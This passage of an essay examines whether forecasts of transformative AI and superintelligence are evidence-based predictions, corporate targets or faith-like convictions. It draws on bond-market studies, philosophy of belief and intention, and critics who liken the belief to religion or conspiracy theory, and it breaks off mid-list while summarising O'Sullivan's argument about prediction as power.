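The link between growth and interest rates is also less certain than the equation suggests. Using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

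### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on so many things that their changes around AI news may be more informative than their level. If investors take transformative AI seriously, a new model that changes their expectations about its arrival should move long-term bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested this on the 30 release dates for which they had recorded revisions to Metaculus forecasts.

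Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the declines lasted for about six weeks after a release. They were concentrated around the 17 releases that had brought the Metaculus date forward, whereas the theory predicts that faster progress raises yields.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year. Over 15 trading days either side of a release, the decline was larger than chance would usually produce ($p = 0.039$, after allowing for the many bonds they examined). Over 30 days, it wasn't clearly larger ($p = 0.13$). For the 17 "faster" releases alone, the decline was larger than chance would usually produce over both windows ($p = 0.007$ and $0.040$). A stricter test, which shifts the whole series of yields in time,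 supported only the result for the shorter window.

The result didn't depend on any one release, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders see models early. METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, but a week is too short to explain all of the early decline.

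The standard model implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. If nothing between releases reversed the growth effect, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, most of a rich economy's normal growth. There is no obvious reason why good news about AI progress would have either effect. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes large and the model restrictive.

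Economists have proposed several other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the people who set bond prices expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. The gains from AI may instead go to rich households that save a lot and buy safe assets. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* draws on work by Howard Kung and James Paron to suggest a third possibility, that AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around releases, which gives this last idea little support.

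In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the economist Dan Björkegren calls the falling yields a puzzle. He found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A general change in expected growth wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

The same fall in yields has supported opposite conclusions. When the first version of the study covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The study's July 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously. Both readings are defensible, but neither gives a date for transformative AI. "No" refers to the direction of the change in yields, and the later conclusion refers to the fact that yields reacted at all.

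Someone who believes in short timelines might bet against bonds, but they lose money when yields fall on the news they were waiting for. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the value of a fund holding 20-year bonds by about 2%.

### How believers live

The last kind of evidence is how forecasters live. The blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (March 2026) argues that people who predict the end of the world through AI can't really believe it, because they all still live as they did "five, ten, twenty years ago".

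This is not true of everyone. Christiano bet on his views. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth millions of dollars. Many others chose their careers because of what they expected from AI.

Most forecasts should also change a person's life less than the argument implies. If there is a 20% chance that savings will be worthless in 30 years, because everyone is either dead or rich, the effect on a saver is about the same as earning 0.7 points less interest a year. Nobody would notice the difference in how a neighbour lives. Even a person who expects disaster has reason to keep a pension and look after their health, because these matter only if disaster doesn't happen.

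Very confident forecasts are different, because someone who is 95% sure that transformation will make their savings irrelevant by 2030, and who still pays the maximum into a pension they can't touch until 2050, is acting as if they were much less sure. Chow and colleagues cite evidence that people react when they learn their lives will probably be short. Those who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But they had a reliable test result, whereas a forecaster who relies on an argument may accept its conclusion without feeling it in the same way. Habit, family and the possibility of being wrong also discourage people from suddenly changing their lives.

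Acting on a forecast is also weak evidence that the forecast is correct. Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but members of doomsday movements have given up everything they owned and still been wrong. Such a sacrifice may also make the belief harder to abandon.

Companies put far more money behind their expectations than any individual does. Sarma and colleagues regard investment in AI as an informed bet by people with something to lose. A study that Andrews and Farboodi cite argues that technology companies' spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth with large uncertainty. But a company can recover the cost of a data centre by selling coding assistants. It can invest hundreds of billions of dollars because it expects a very profitable product, whether or not its chief executive is right about superintelligence.

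## Forecasts, intentions and convictions

Someone who gives up a fortune over a prediction may be very sure of it or very attached to it, and an observer can't tell which from the sacrifice alone. Van Leeuwen (2022) argues in *Two Concepts of Belief Strength* that people use "strong belief" for both certainty and attachment, and that they often have one without the other.

### Being sure and being attached

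He defines epistemic confidence as how close to knowledge a person feels a belief is. Identity centrality is how much they experience the belief as part of their social identity, which includes whatever makes them a member of a group or helps them gain a position they want.

His invented example is Johan, a young Afrikaner who tells everyone he meets that his late father opposed apartheid. This belief is central to who Johan is, even though he has little evidence for it and sometimes suspects that his father made it up. He is certain that Istanbul used to be called Constantinople, and has good evidence for it, but that hardly matters to him.

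AI forecasters can differ in the same way. One engineer may be 95% sure that next year's models will be better than this year's and not care much either way. Another may privately doubt that superintelligence will arrive before 2040, even though her job, friendships and reputation depend on her expecting it sooner.

Van Leeuwen expects the two kinds of strength, confidence and centrality to identity, to behave differently. Evidence limits what people can be confident of, and contrary evidence makes them less confident. They use beliefs held with confidence to get things done. People take on identity-central beliefs by choice or through the people they associate with, and tend to give them up after a conflict of values with the group or its leaders. They express these beliefs in symbolic acts and shows of solidarity. He presents these differences as likely, with exceptions, rather than as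 established findings.

Most questionnaires can't distinguish certainty from loyalty. On one scale of Christian belief, which runs from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), a churchgoer might mark +3 for either reason. Van Leeuwen suggests asking directly about the differences, such as whether a person would be more likely to drop the belief because of contrary evidence or because of a quarrel with the group's leaders. He thinks such a survey would be hard to design and would produce noisy results.

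Surveys of AI researchers collect probabilities, which come closer to measuring confidence. But respondents whose friends and colleagues all expect AGI soon may give a high probability partly to fit in, so it would also help to ask how those people would react to an estimate half as high.

Van Leeuwen has built the distinction into a wider theory, in which much of what people call religious belief is a separate attitude, "religious credence". An ordinary factual belief, such as that there is beer in the fridge, is involuntary and disappears when the fridge turns out to be empty. It guides action in every setting and forms the background to the person's other thoughts. Religious credence has none of these features. People choose it, evidence rarely removes it, and it guides them mainly in religious settings. They can therefore hold both kinds of attitude about the world and use one without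 correcting the other.

One published criticism is that weak belief would explain much of the same behaviour. People who pray for a cure usually also see a doctor, which suggests that they aren't certain the prayer will work. Someone who was 75% confident in prayer would do the same. Similarly, if AI forecasters keep paying into a pension, their payments are consistent with either a moderate forecast or a conviction they set aside in everyday life.

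The critic also doubts that the line is so sharp. People commonly ignore some of the evidence on secular subjects they care about, and partly choose what to be persuaded by. Beliefs about AI timelines probably include many of these mixed cases, so it makes more sense to ask how much a belief responds to evidence than to sort forecasters into two groups.

### Predictions and targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a statement of what the company intends to do, though it also sounds like a forecast.

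*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) distinguishes an expression of intention from an estimate of the future by how the speaker would justify it. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." Asked why, one student says he has failed every other exam in the course, which is evidence, so he is making a prediction. Another says she wants to annoy her parents, which is a reason to fail on purpose, so she is expressing an intention.

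The test works on OpenAI's date. "Because our agents' success rate on long research tasks is rising this fast" would support a forecast, while "because we want to get there first" would support an intention. A company can give both answers. It can also say that it always hits its targets. That looks like evidence about the world but, as Speaks notes of a similar reply, it counts as evidence only if the speaker already has the intention.

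Prediction and intention also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with one that a detective makes while following the shopper round the store. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should correct the list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket.

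If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, a forecaster who expected one should revise the estimate, as the detective would. OpenAI will have missed its goal, and should either keep working toward it or give it up. If the company instead loosened its definition until an existing system qualified, it would be like a shopper who crosses out whatever she forgot to buy.

A target commits the company to some beliefs. In Anscombe's account, nobody can act in order to bring something about while accepting that the act won't bring it about. So a company that privately thought an automated researcher impossible by March 2028 would be insincere in setting that target. But it could sincerely set the target if it put the chance of success at 30%, because an ambitious date may be worth setting even if the company will probably miss it. Outsiders therefore can't infer a probability from the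 target alone, and anyone who cites March 2028 as evidence that AI research will be automated by then has to supply their own estimate of how likely that is.

People can intend to do one thing and predict that they will do the opposite. The head of an AI company might say "we are not going to release an unsafe model" and mean it, while believing that competition will eventually push the company into releasing one.

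### Targets that help to bring about what they announce

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe how an optimistic forecast attracts funding and talented people, which can speed up development, while a pessimistic one may reduce investment. Their main example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The shared schedule also let suppliers, investors and governments plan for the same date.

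A forecast can also delay or prevent the event it predicts. For example, a forecast of danger may lead governments to restrict AI.

This makes confident announcements harder to judge, but it doesn't excuse exaggeration. Suppose an AI milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if investors give it no chance at all, and every ten points of probability that investors assign to it add five points to the real chance. With $b$ for the investors' belief, the real chance is

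$$0.2 + 0.5b$$

Suppose a project's chance of success is 20% plus half of whatever chance investors believe it has. If a company head persuades them that the chance is 90%, it rises to 65%. The announcement has more than tripled the chance of success but is still far too confident. Only an announcement of 40% would be accurate, since $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The size of the effect in this example is invented, and nobody knows how strongly real announcements affect the chance of success.

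Money also can't guarantee that a target is met. Engineers could pursue Moore's law because smaller transistors were possible and they broadly knew how to make them. If superintelligence needs an insight that nobody has had, setting a target may bring in funding for more people to look for it, but it can't determine when they will find it.

### Committing before the evidence is in

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's account, a person has faith in a claim if they are willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence. Faith in this sense doesn't require group loyalty, and the person's confidence can be exactly what the evidence supports.

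Suppose an investor is 80% sure that a milestone will arrive in time for a new data centre to pay off. The investor gains 100 if it does and loses 100 if it doesn't, so building now is worth 60 on average. If the investor could wait and learn the answer for certain, they would build only if the answer was yes, and the average would be 80. Waiting is therefore worth up to 20. If a delay costs more than that, perhaps because a competitor gets there first, it is rational to build now.

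Some evidence isn't worth waiting for, even if it costs very little, because it couldn't change the decision. A study that gives the right answer 70% of the time could at worst cut the investor's confidence from 80% to 63%, and the investor would still build at 63%.

I. J. Good, who predicted an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, later proved that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. Buchak accepts that under the standard theory of rational choice, which compares averages, faith is rational only if a person must give something up to gather evidence or postpone the decision. She also defends a more permissive theory, in which people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes. Faith can then be rational even if the evidence is free, because the evidence might be misleading and lead the person to abandon a good decision.

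Her account fits many people in AI who have committed themselves early, including researchers who changed careers because they thought waiting for proof would leave too little time to work on safety. It justifies acting on the current odds, but not raising one's estimate of them. It gives even less support to ignoring a benchmark result that is already available, since reading it would not delay the work.

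### Inevitable or probable

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society. It distinguishes strong transformationalists, who think the transformation is inevitable, from weak ones, who think it is probable.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took the strong view in 1983, writing that the process leading to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted but that this was "not important". Sam Altman called the coming progress "unstoppable" in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Nick Bostrom took the weak view in 2009, when he thought that present trends would probably continue and that superintelligence was probably feasible, but that nobody could guarantee either.

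Fisher and Severini also divide sceptics, but along different lines. Weak sceptics make their own long-range predictions and expect slower growth, while strong sceptics mostly think such predictions are impossible or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. A strong sceptic of this kind isn't certain that superintelligence is far off, and is no more justified in saying "not before 2100" than Vinge was in saying "inevitable".

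People can call something inevitable without holding it as a conviction. They are certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, for example, but don't build their identity around it. A forecaster can also hold an uncertain forecast as a conviction, saying "40% by 2030" because everyone in their group says so and feeling disloyal at the thought of saying 10%.

Fisher and Severini suspect that some respectable probabilities began as convictions. Bostrom later took his dates from surveys of experts, including one in which about two thirds of respondents came from conferences run by its organisers. Averaging the answers of committed people produces a number that looks neutral but may still reflect their convictions. The later AI Impacts surveys are less open to this objection because they invited authors from large machine-learning conferences. The first of them still gave a 50% date of 2061.

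### Is the dispute about history?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that the two camps disagree less about technology than about how history works. They reduce the dispute to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far back and ahead one should look when predicting technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

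If they are right, people who agree on the data should still disagree about the future, and new technical results should rarely change anyone's forecast.

The first of these predictions fits the evidence well. Theodore Modis, a critic of Ray Kurzweil, supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book on the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast to follow. Kurzweil interpreted the data as exponential growth, but Modis thought they showed the middle of an S-curve. Sarma and colleagues found similar disagreements among people with the same data and suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence.

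The evidence fits the second prediction poorly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later when it rebuilt its model and earlier when METR published its estimate for Anthropic. A disagreement about the shape of history shouldn't depend on a measurement at one company. The AI Impacts surveys are more ambiguous, because the 13-year shift after ChatGPT seemed to reflect a general impression more than a technical judgement.

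The three questions are also easier to answer than Fisher and Severini suggest. A forecast of what a machine will do doesn't depend on whether it is truly intelligent. If machines can do every job more cheaply than people, the economic effects will follow whether or not philosophers agree that the machines understand the work. The question of how far back to look matters more for Kurzweil's curve, which begins with the Big Bang, than for METR's, which begins in 2019.

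The third question, about the pace of innovation, is hard but empirical. Fisher and Severini cite a study of several industries which found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so keeping up the same pace takes twice as much research after each such period. Timeline modellers argue about the same quantity when they estimate how quickly AI software gets harder to improve.

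Data can refute a view of history too, though slowly. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and rising. Modis had candidly said that his forecast was only notional, which made the error easier to dismiss.

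Fisher and Severini's claim therefore describes the argument between Kurzweil and Modis well, and it still applies to the choice of reference class, such as whether AI will spread like electricity or like cloud software. It is too strong for forecasts of the next few years, where much of the dispute is about reliability, computing power and the speed of research, which can all be measured.

Fisher and Severini make a stronger case about the effects of believing that AGI is inevitable. Companies and governments that think somebody is bound to build AGI have a strong reason to build it first. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

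### Observable marks

Nobody can look inside a forecaster's head, but the differences between the attitudes should show in what people say and do.

| Mark | Forecast | Intention | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | A probability that changes with the evidence | A date, often without odds | Certainty, or odds that never change |
| Disconfirming evidence | The forecaster names it beforehand | Only evidence that the plan won't work matters | None, or the believer rejects it when it arrives |
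| Response to failure | Revise the estimate and the method | Try harder or give up the goal | Reinterpret the claim and keep it |
| Treatment of critics | Answer the argument and accept corrections | Ask whether the objection affects the plan | Explain the criticism by the critic's motives or loyalties |

The first two rows follow from the link between confidence and evidence. Someone estimating a quantity can say what would change the estimate, but a member defending a group's belief has no reason to. The third row applies the distinction between the shopper and the detective. The fourth follows from identity centrality, because if a belief marks who belongs to a group, members see a critic as an outsider before they consider the critic's information.

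None of the marks is conclusive. A person can learn to put odds on everything, as people in forecasting circles do, and remain just as attached to the conclusion. A revision can also be a reaction to noise, which the belief-movement test is meant to detect. Motives, too, are sometimes relevant. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed people who warn about AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", while the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to a political ideology. Either side could be right about someone's motives without having answered that person's arguments.

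The AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI, an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, meets most of the criteria well. It gives odds and a deadline. The group had also published a number for AI's effect on research, admitted that the number was wrong, and paid titotal for finding mistakes in an earlier model. The forecast is weak on disconfirming evidence because, with odds around 50%, the absence of TED-AI in 2028 would count only mildly against the group. The November revision was also easy to make, since it brought the dates closer to the group's best-known scenario. The group's decision in 2025 to push its dates back, amid public ridicule, was better evidence that it follows the data.

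On the sceptical side, Gary Marcus agreed the terms of a bet with Miles Brundage, who disagreed with him. The bet lists tasks and a deadline, so it is clear what would prove Marcus wrong. The odds are weaker evidence of his confidence, because on the money alone he needed only a 9% chance of winning to accept. Nobody can know how he would respond to losing until the bet is settled.

His statement that projections of imminent AGI have always been "widely off the mark" does much worse because it has no odds or deadline. The same person can make a testable forecast one year and a sweeping dismissal the next, so the marks are better for judging statements than for labelling people.

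### True convictions and bad forecasts

A conviction or forecast can turn out to be correct even if the reasoning behind it was poor. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, Vinge will have been right that it was coming, though he had no good grounds for calling it inevitable in 1983. If a superhuman coder appears in August 2027, it will match the date from the original *AI 2027* model, even though that date depended partly on a bug in the model's code. A careful forecaster who gave that date a 10% chance will still have made a better-reasoned forecast.

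Showing that a forecaster holds a conviction changes how much weight their forecast deserves, but it isn't direct evidence about AI. Suppose a forecaster would be 80% likely to say "soon" if superintelligence were near and 40% likely if it weren't. Hearing them say "soon" should double a listener's odds that it is near. If they would say "soon" in either case, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the listener's odds should neither rise nor fall, because a forecast they would make whatever the truth is not evidence for or against what it predicts.

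## The charge that belief in superintelligence is a faith

Critics who call belief in superintelligence a faith can mean at least four things: that it resembles apocalyptic religion, that nothing could refute it, that believers committed themselves before they had evidence, or that it gives power to the people who spread it. The advances of 2026 badly damage the argument about prior commitment, weaken the comparison with religion, and hardly affect the other two arguments.

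### The resemblance to apocalyptic religion

In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about robots with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. The ancient believers expected God to end history, create a new world and raise people in perfect bodies. In the robot books, people upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome.

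In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who grew up in an evangelical church, likens the singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the final judgment, and freezing the dead for later revival to resurrection. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, effective altruism and five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and Torres calls this group of movements a "secular religion".

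A resemblance doesn't show that a belief is false. To get that conclusion, a critic needs something like this:

1. The expectation of superintelligence has the form of an apocalyptic prophecy, in which an immensely powerful being will soon arrive and either save or destroy everyone.
2. Prophecies of that form have always failed.
3. So this one will probably fail too.

In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared believers in superintelligence to people in robes who come to your door and announce that a UFO will land in two years. He argued that you don't have to refute such people point by point, because everything about them suggests a cult.

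There is some evidence that belief in superintelligence resembles a faith. *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, recounts that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office. But the resemblance depends partly on how broadly millennialism is defined. The Social Science Research Council cites the historian Frederick Baumgartner, who describes it as the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming and will change everything. By this definition, anyone who expects transformative AI is a millennialist, and so was anyone who correctly foresaw the industrial revolution.

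The comparison also groups together people who expect very different things from AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to be about as transformative as the internet. Many safety advocates think AI could kill everyone, or make people immortal and house them in a vast structure around the sun, and only their predictions sound like prophecy. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls TESCREAL "highly polemical" and says that it ignores much of AI's history. Torres answers that the movement is dangerous enough to justify being upset.

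Some scholars of religion dislike how critics use the comparison. In SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age*, Suzanne van Geuns argues that scholars should use the term "secular religion" to work out where to look when people promise a new age. She thinks Torres instead uses it as an accusation, to expose a belief that only pretends to be secular.

Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they lost their faith. This may explain why the idea appealed to one person, or to many, but it has no bearing on what machines will be able to do. A belief's origin matters when the believer's word is the main evidence for it, but much less when researchers can time people on a task and then check whether an AI completes it.

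### The dispute over "The AI messiah"

The second premise, about the failure of past prophecies, led to an unusually good argument online. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine a man who says that God is coming, maybe in 200 years or maybe in only 20. The man says that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare, and will all die or worse if they don't. Briggs thought that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment (making AI act as people intend) had the same form. He gave this claim almost no weight because the many earlier ones like it had all been wrong. Surveys of experts close to the community wouldn't change his mind much, because trusting such people would have been a mistake in the past.

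A commenter replied with three other warnings. In 1942, a physicist says atomic weapons are coming. In January 2020, a doctor says a new disease could spread around the world and kill millions. In 1519, scouts tell the Aztecs that strangers have landed in giant boats, and some priests think a god has returned. The priests have been wrong every time before, but the strangers soon destroy the empire. None of these upheavals depended on religion being true, so a reference class that includes these cases has some warnings that preceded real upheavals.

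Briggs answered that he meant a narrower class, in which a godlike creature brings heaven to those who prepare and death to those who don't. Conquest fits only the second half of that description. Another commenter liked the Aztec example but could think of hardly any invasion that turned out well for people who prepared, and suggested the American naval expedition that opened Japan to trade as the closest case. The first commenter offered New Zealand's Musket Wars, a series of up to 3,000 battles and raids between 1807 and 1837. Māori tribes that got guns early won land from their neighbours, although the wars were terrible for the Māori as a whole.

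The record of failed prophecies may also contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. The same commenter pointed out that most religions don't promise a saviour who will transform the world, and that Christianity has probably inspired many of the stories that do. If 100 independent prophecies had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, but if all 100 were variations on five original ones, the chance would be 1 in 7. The result depends heavily on what one counts as a separate failure, though neither number is a sensible forecast for AI.

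Choosing a different reference class can't settle this, because each side can find one that supports its view. A commenter gave a better reply by asking what we should think if the man could show that praying to the approaching god already worked. If anyone could learn to do it, companies had made billions from it, and the prayers were becoming more effective every year, we should take him seriously.

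The objection to comparing belief in superintelligence with religious faith was good in 2022 and is much stronger now. Since then, the leading models have progressed from doing tasks that take people minutes to doing tasks that take people many hours, and customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year to use these models. No religious prophecy has had comparable evidence. But this evidence supports the claim that AI is becoming powerful, not that it will bring immortality or extinction. The advances of 2026 therefore weaken the comparison with religion much more for forecasts of capable AI than for predictions of those outcomes.

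Other replies were less convincing. One commenter argued that people who work on AI risk reason more carefully than most believers in an apocalypse, and encourage criticism. That may be true, but almost any movement would say the same about its own members. Another noted that environmentalists also warn of a disaster that people can avoid by changing their ways. But climate forecasts have earned trust through their track record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old climate projections with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with it. AI forecasters have only a few years of such results, and none yet on superintelligence.

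Briggs later said he should have separated two ideas. He still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. But people raised in cultures shaped by Christianity or Judaism may use a messianic story to express their hopes and fears about AI, whatever AI goes on to do. He therefore didn't think a bad story justified complacency about AI.

### Can anything refute it?

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compares AGI with a conspiracy theory instead of a religion. He argues that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and that believers choose a new date when a predicted one passes. A belief that can survive any outcome doesn't depend on evidence. Heaven grants that the analogy isn't perfect and says he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real achievements.

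The MIT Technology Review article has good evidence that the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is vague. Shane Legg, who suggested the term for a book title, told the magazine that he hadn't had an especially clear definition and was thinking of a field of study more than a machine. The book's editor, Ben Goertzel, doubts that language models will become AGI but added that "you can't prove it's not true". An unnamed executive at an AI company said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from high-paying trading firms if it were further off, and there would be no point in joining if it were closer. This is only one anonymous remark, but it is the most damaging evidence in the article because it attributes the predicted date to recruitment rather than to progress in AI.

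Heaven's main example of a moving date is weaker. He writes that when GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, believers pushed their dates back instead of concluding that AGI was unattainable, at least with language models. He compares this with a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When some died, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

A disappointing model should make a forecaster expect slower progress, but it is much weaker evidence that AGI is impossible. After GPT-5, Redwood Research lowered its probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The people in Arizona who believe they are immortal made no similar revision, such as predicting that they would live to 150 instead.

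Nobody can refute the claim that AGI will arrive some day, or the claim that people will some day live on Mars, and neither justifies spending a great deal of money this year. Forecasts with numbers or deadlines can be proved wrong, and some have been, such as Musk's for 2025 and the AI Futures Project's for how much AI would speed up research. So Heaven's charge is fair to only some believers.

Lindsay (2025), a scholar of international security, similarly complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AGI's prophets contradict themselves. He cites a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others in which AI creates order and chaos, certainty and ignorance. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks such stories can justify any conclusion. But a writer who says that AI could lead to a single dominant power or to a war among several is describing two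 possible futures, which is not a contradiction. The fault is the lack of probabilities, without which readers can't tell which future to prepare for.

The advances of 2026 haven't made the definitions clearer. Tech Policy Press describes a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI by whether it could generate $100 billion in profit. That criterion can be verified, but it measures commercial success rather than what the AI can do. The vagueness may matter more now than it did in 2025, because AI is good enough for people to claim that AGI is already here, as 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey did.

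### Festinger and the flying saucers

The idea that believers become more fervent when a prediction fails comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the group then held its beliefs more firmly and began looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. Winning converts eases the discomfort, because a belief seems more plausible when others share it. If people generally react this way, believers in superintelligence will promote the idea more insistently when predicted dates pass without it.

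Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues instead that Martin recanted, her group broke up and its efforts to win converts stopped. An online discussion of his paper, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, reproduces his other accusations that the researchers faked psychic messages, secretly manipulated the group and interfered in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly drew on periodicals of the time, one author's original notes and evidence about the followers' later lives.

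If Kelly is right, the believers in the most famous case of doubling down actually gave up, and the critics have lost their best-known example. Not everyone accepts that he has overturned the study, according to a passage from The Debrief quoted by SocraticGadfly (2025) in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*. Even if he has, other groups have outlived their failed prophecies. Dawson (1999) reviewed how such groups cope and urged scholars to look beyond Festinger's theory to the many ways they manage disappointment.

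Yudkowsky also relied on Festinger, as was pointed out in the online discussion. In an essay called "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", he argued that a group can become more extreme after a failure because its doubters leave first. Suppose half the members of a group are 90% sure of a prophecy and half are 50% sure, an average of 70%. The prophecy fails and everyone becomes ten points less sure. If the doubters, now at 40%, then leave, the remaining members average 80%, so the group looks more fervent to an outsider even though each member is less sure than before.

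That arithmetic holds regardless of what happened to Martin's followers. So learning how AI believers respond to missed dates requires following the same people over time, as the LEAP panel does, instead of asking whoever is still in the movement.

### Did the believers decide in advance?

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, gives his account of how the belief formed. He says a community of self-described rationalists spent years working out what a rogue AI would do if somebody built one. After ChatGPT made rapid progress seem possible, they began to ask what would happen *when* somebody built one. According to Newport, they had no new argument that anyone could build one, but they had thought about the danger for so long that they took the excitement as proof that they had been right. He concludes that other people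 shouldn't mistake their conviction for correctness.

Newport's main evidence is a 2025 interview in which, he says, Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would create superintelligence. Newport compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without first showing that cloning one is possible. He says that believers, when pressed, answer that an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, which will build another. Newport calls this a sleight of hand because nobody knows how to make an AI that can take the first step. He supports this with the checkable claim that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demos.

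Newport's claim that nobody has any idea how to begin the first step toward superintelligence was doubtful when he made it and is plainly out of date now. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take people nearly five hours. A year later, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. People still direct that research, and the agents still fail too often at short tasks, so this doesn't show that AI will build superintelligence.

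Newport's history has problems too. In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "point of no return" by 2030. After ChatGPT, the thousands of machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys moved their date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, and most of them had not spent years worrying about rogue AI. Their shift supports Newport's view that a general impression of progress changed people's minds, but it counts against his attributing the change to a prior obsession.

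Some people came to the view late and lost something by doing so. Geoffrey Hinton had spent his career developing neural networks. In 2023 he left Google and told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Yudkowsky is a less convincing example. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help to bring it about. He has since reversed his opinion of whether it would be good, but he still expects it to come.

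The longest reply under Newport's post came from a safety researcher who agrees with him that language models won't lead to superintelligence. He asked readers to suppose that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, that sceptics expected success in 15 years instead of five, and that some founders of the field feared it would cause human extinction. In that case, he argued, a talk about fences would make sense. He thinks the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is about 50%.

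The researcher also corrected one of Newport's examples. In the interview, Yudkowsky said he had to tell "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn, and Newport took this to mean that only early believers could join the discussion. The researcher says Yudkowsky meant people who have only recently heard of AI and assume that language models are the only possible kind.

Another reader gave less weight to expert opinion because experts had also been too optimistic about self-driving cars and fusion power. The reader added that the human brain shows that intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can copy it soon. They compared this to mind reading, which should also be physically possible but which nobody seems close to achieving.

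### Prediction as a claim to power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in what predictions do for the people who make them. In an essay for the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The loudest predictions of superintelligence come from the people building it.
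2. These predictions make them look indispensable, bring in enormous investments and make democratic control seem too slow for the emergency.
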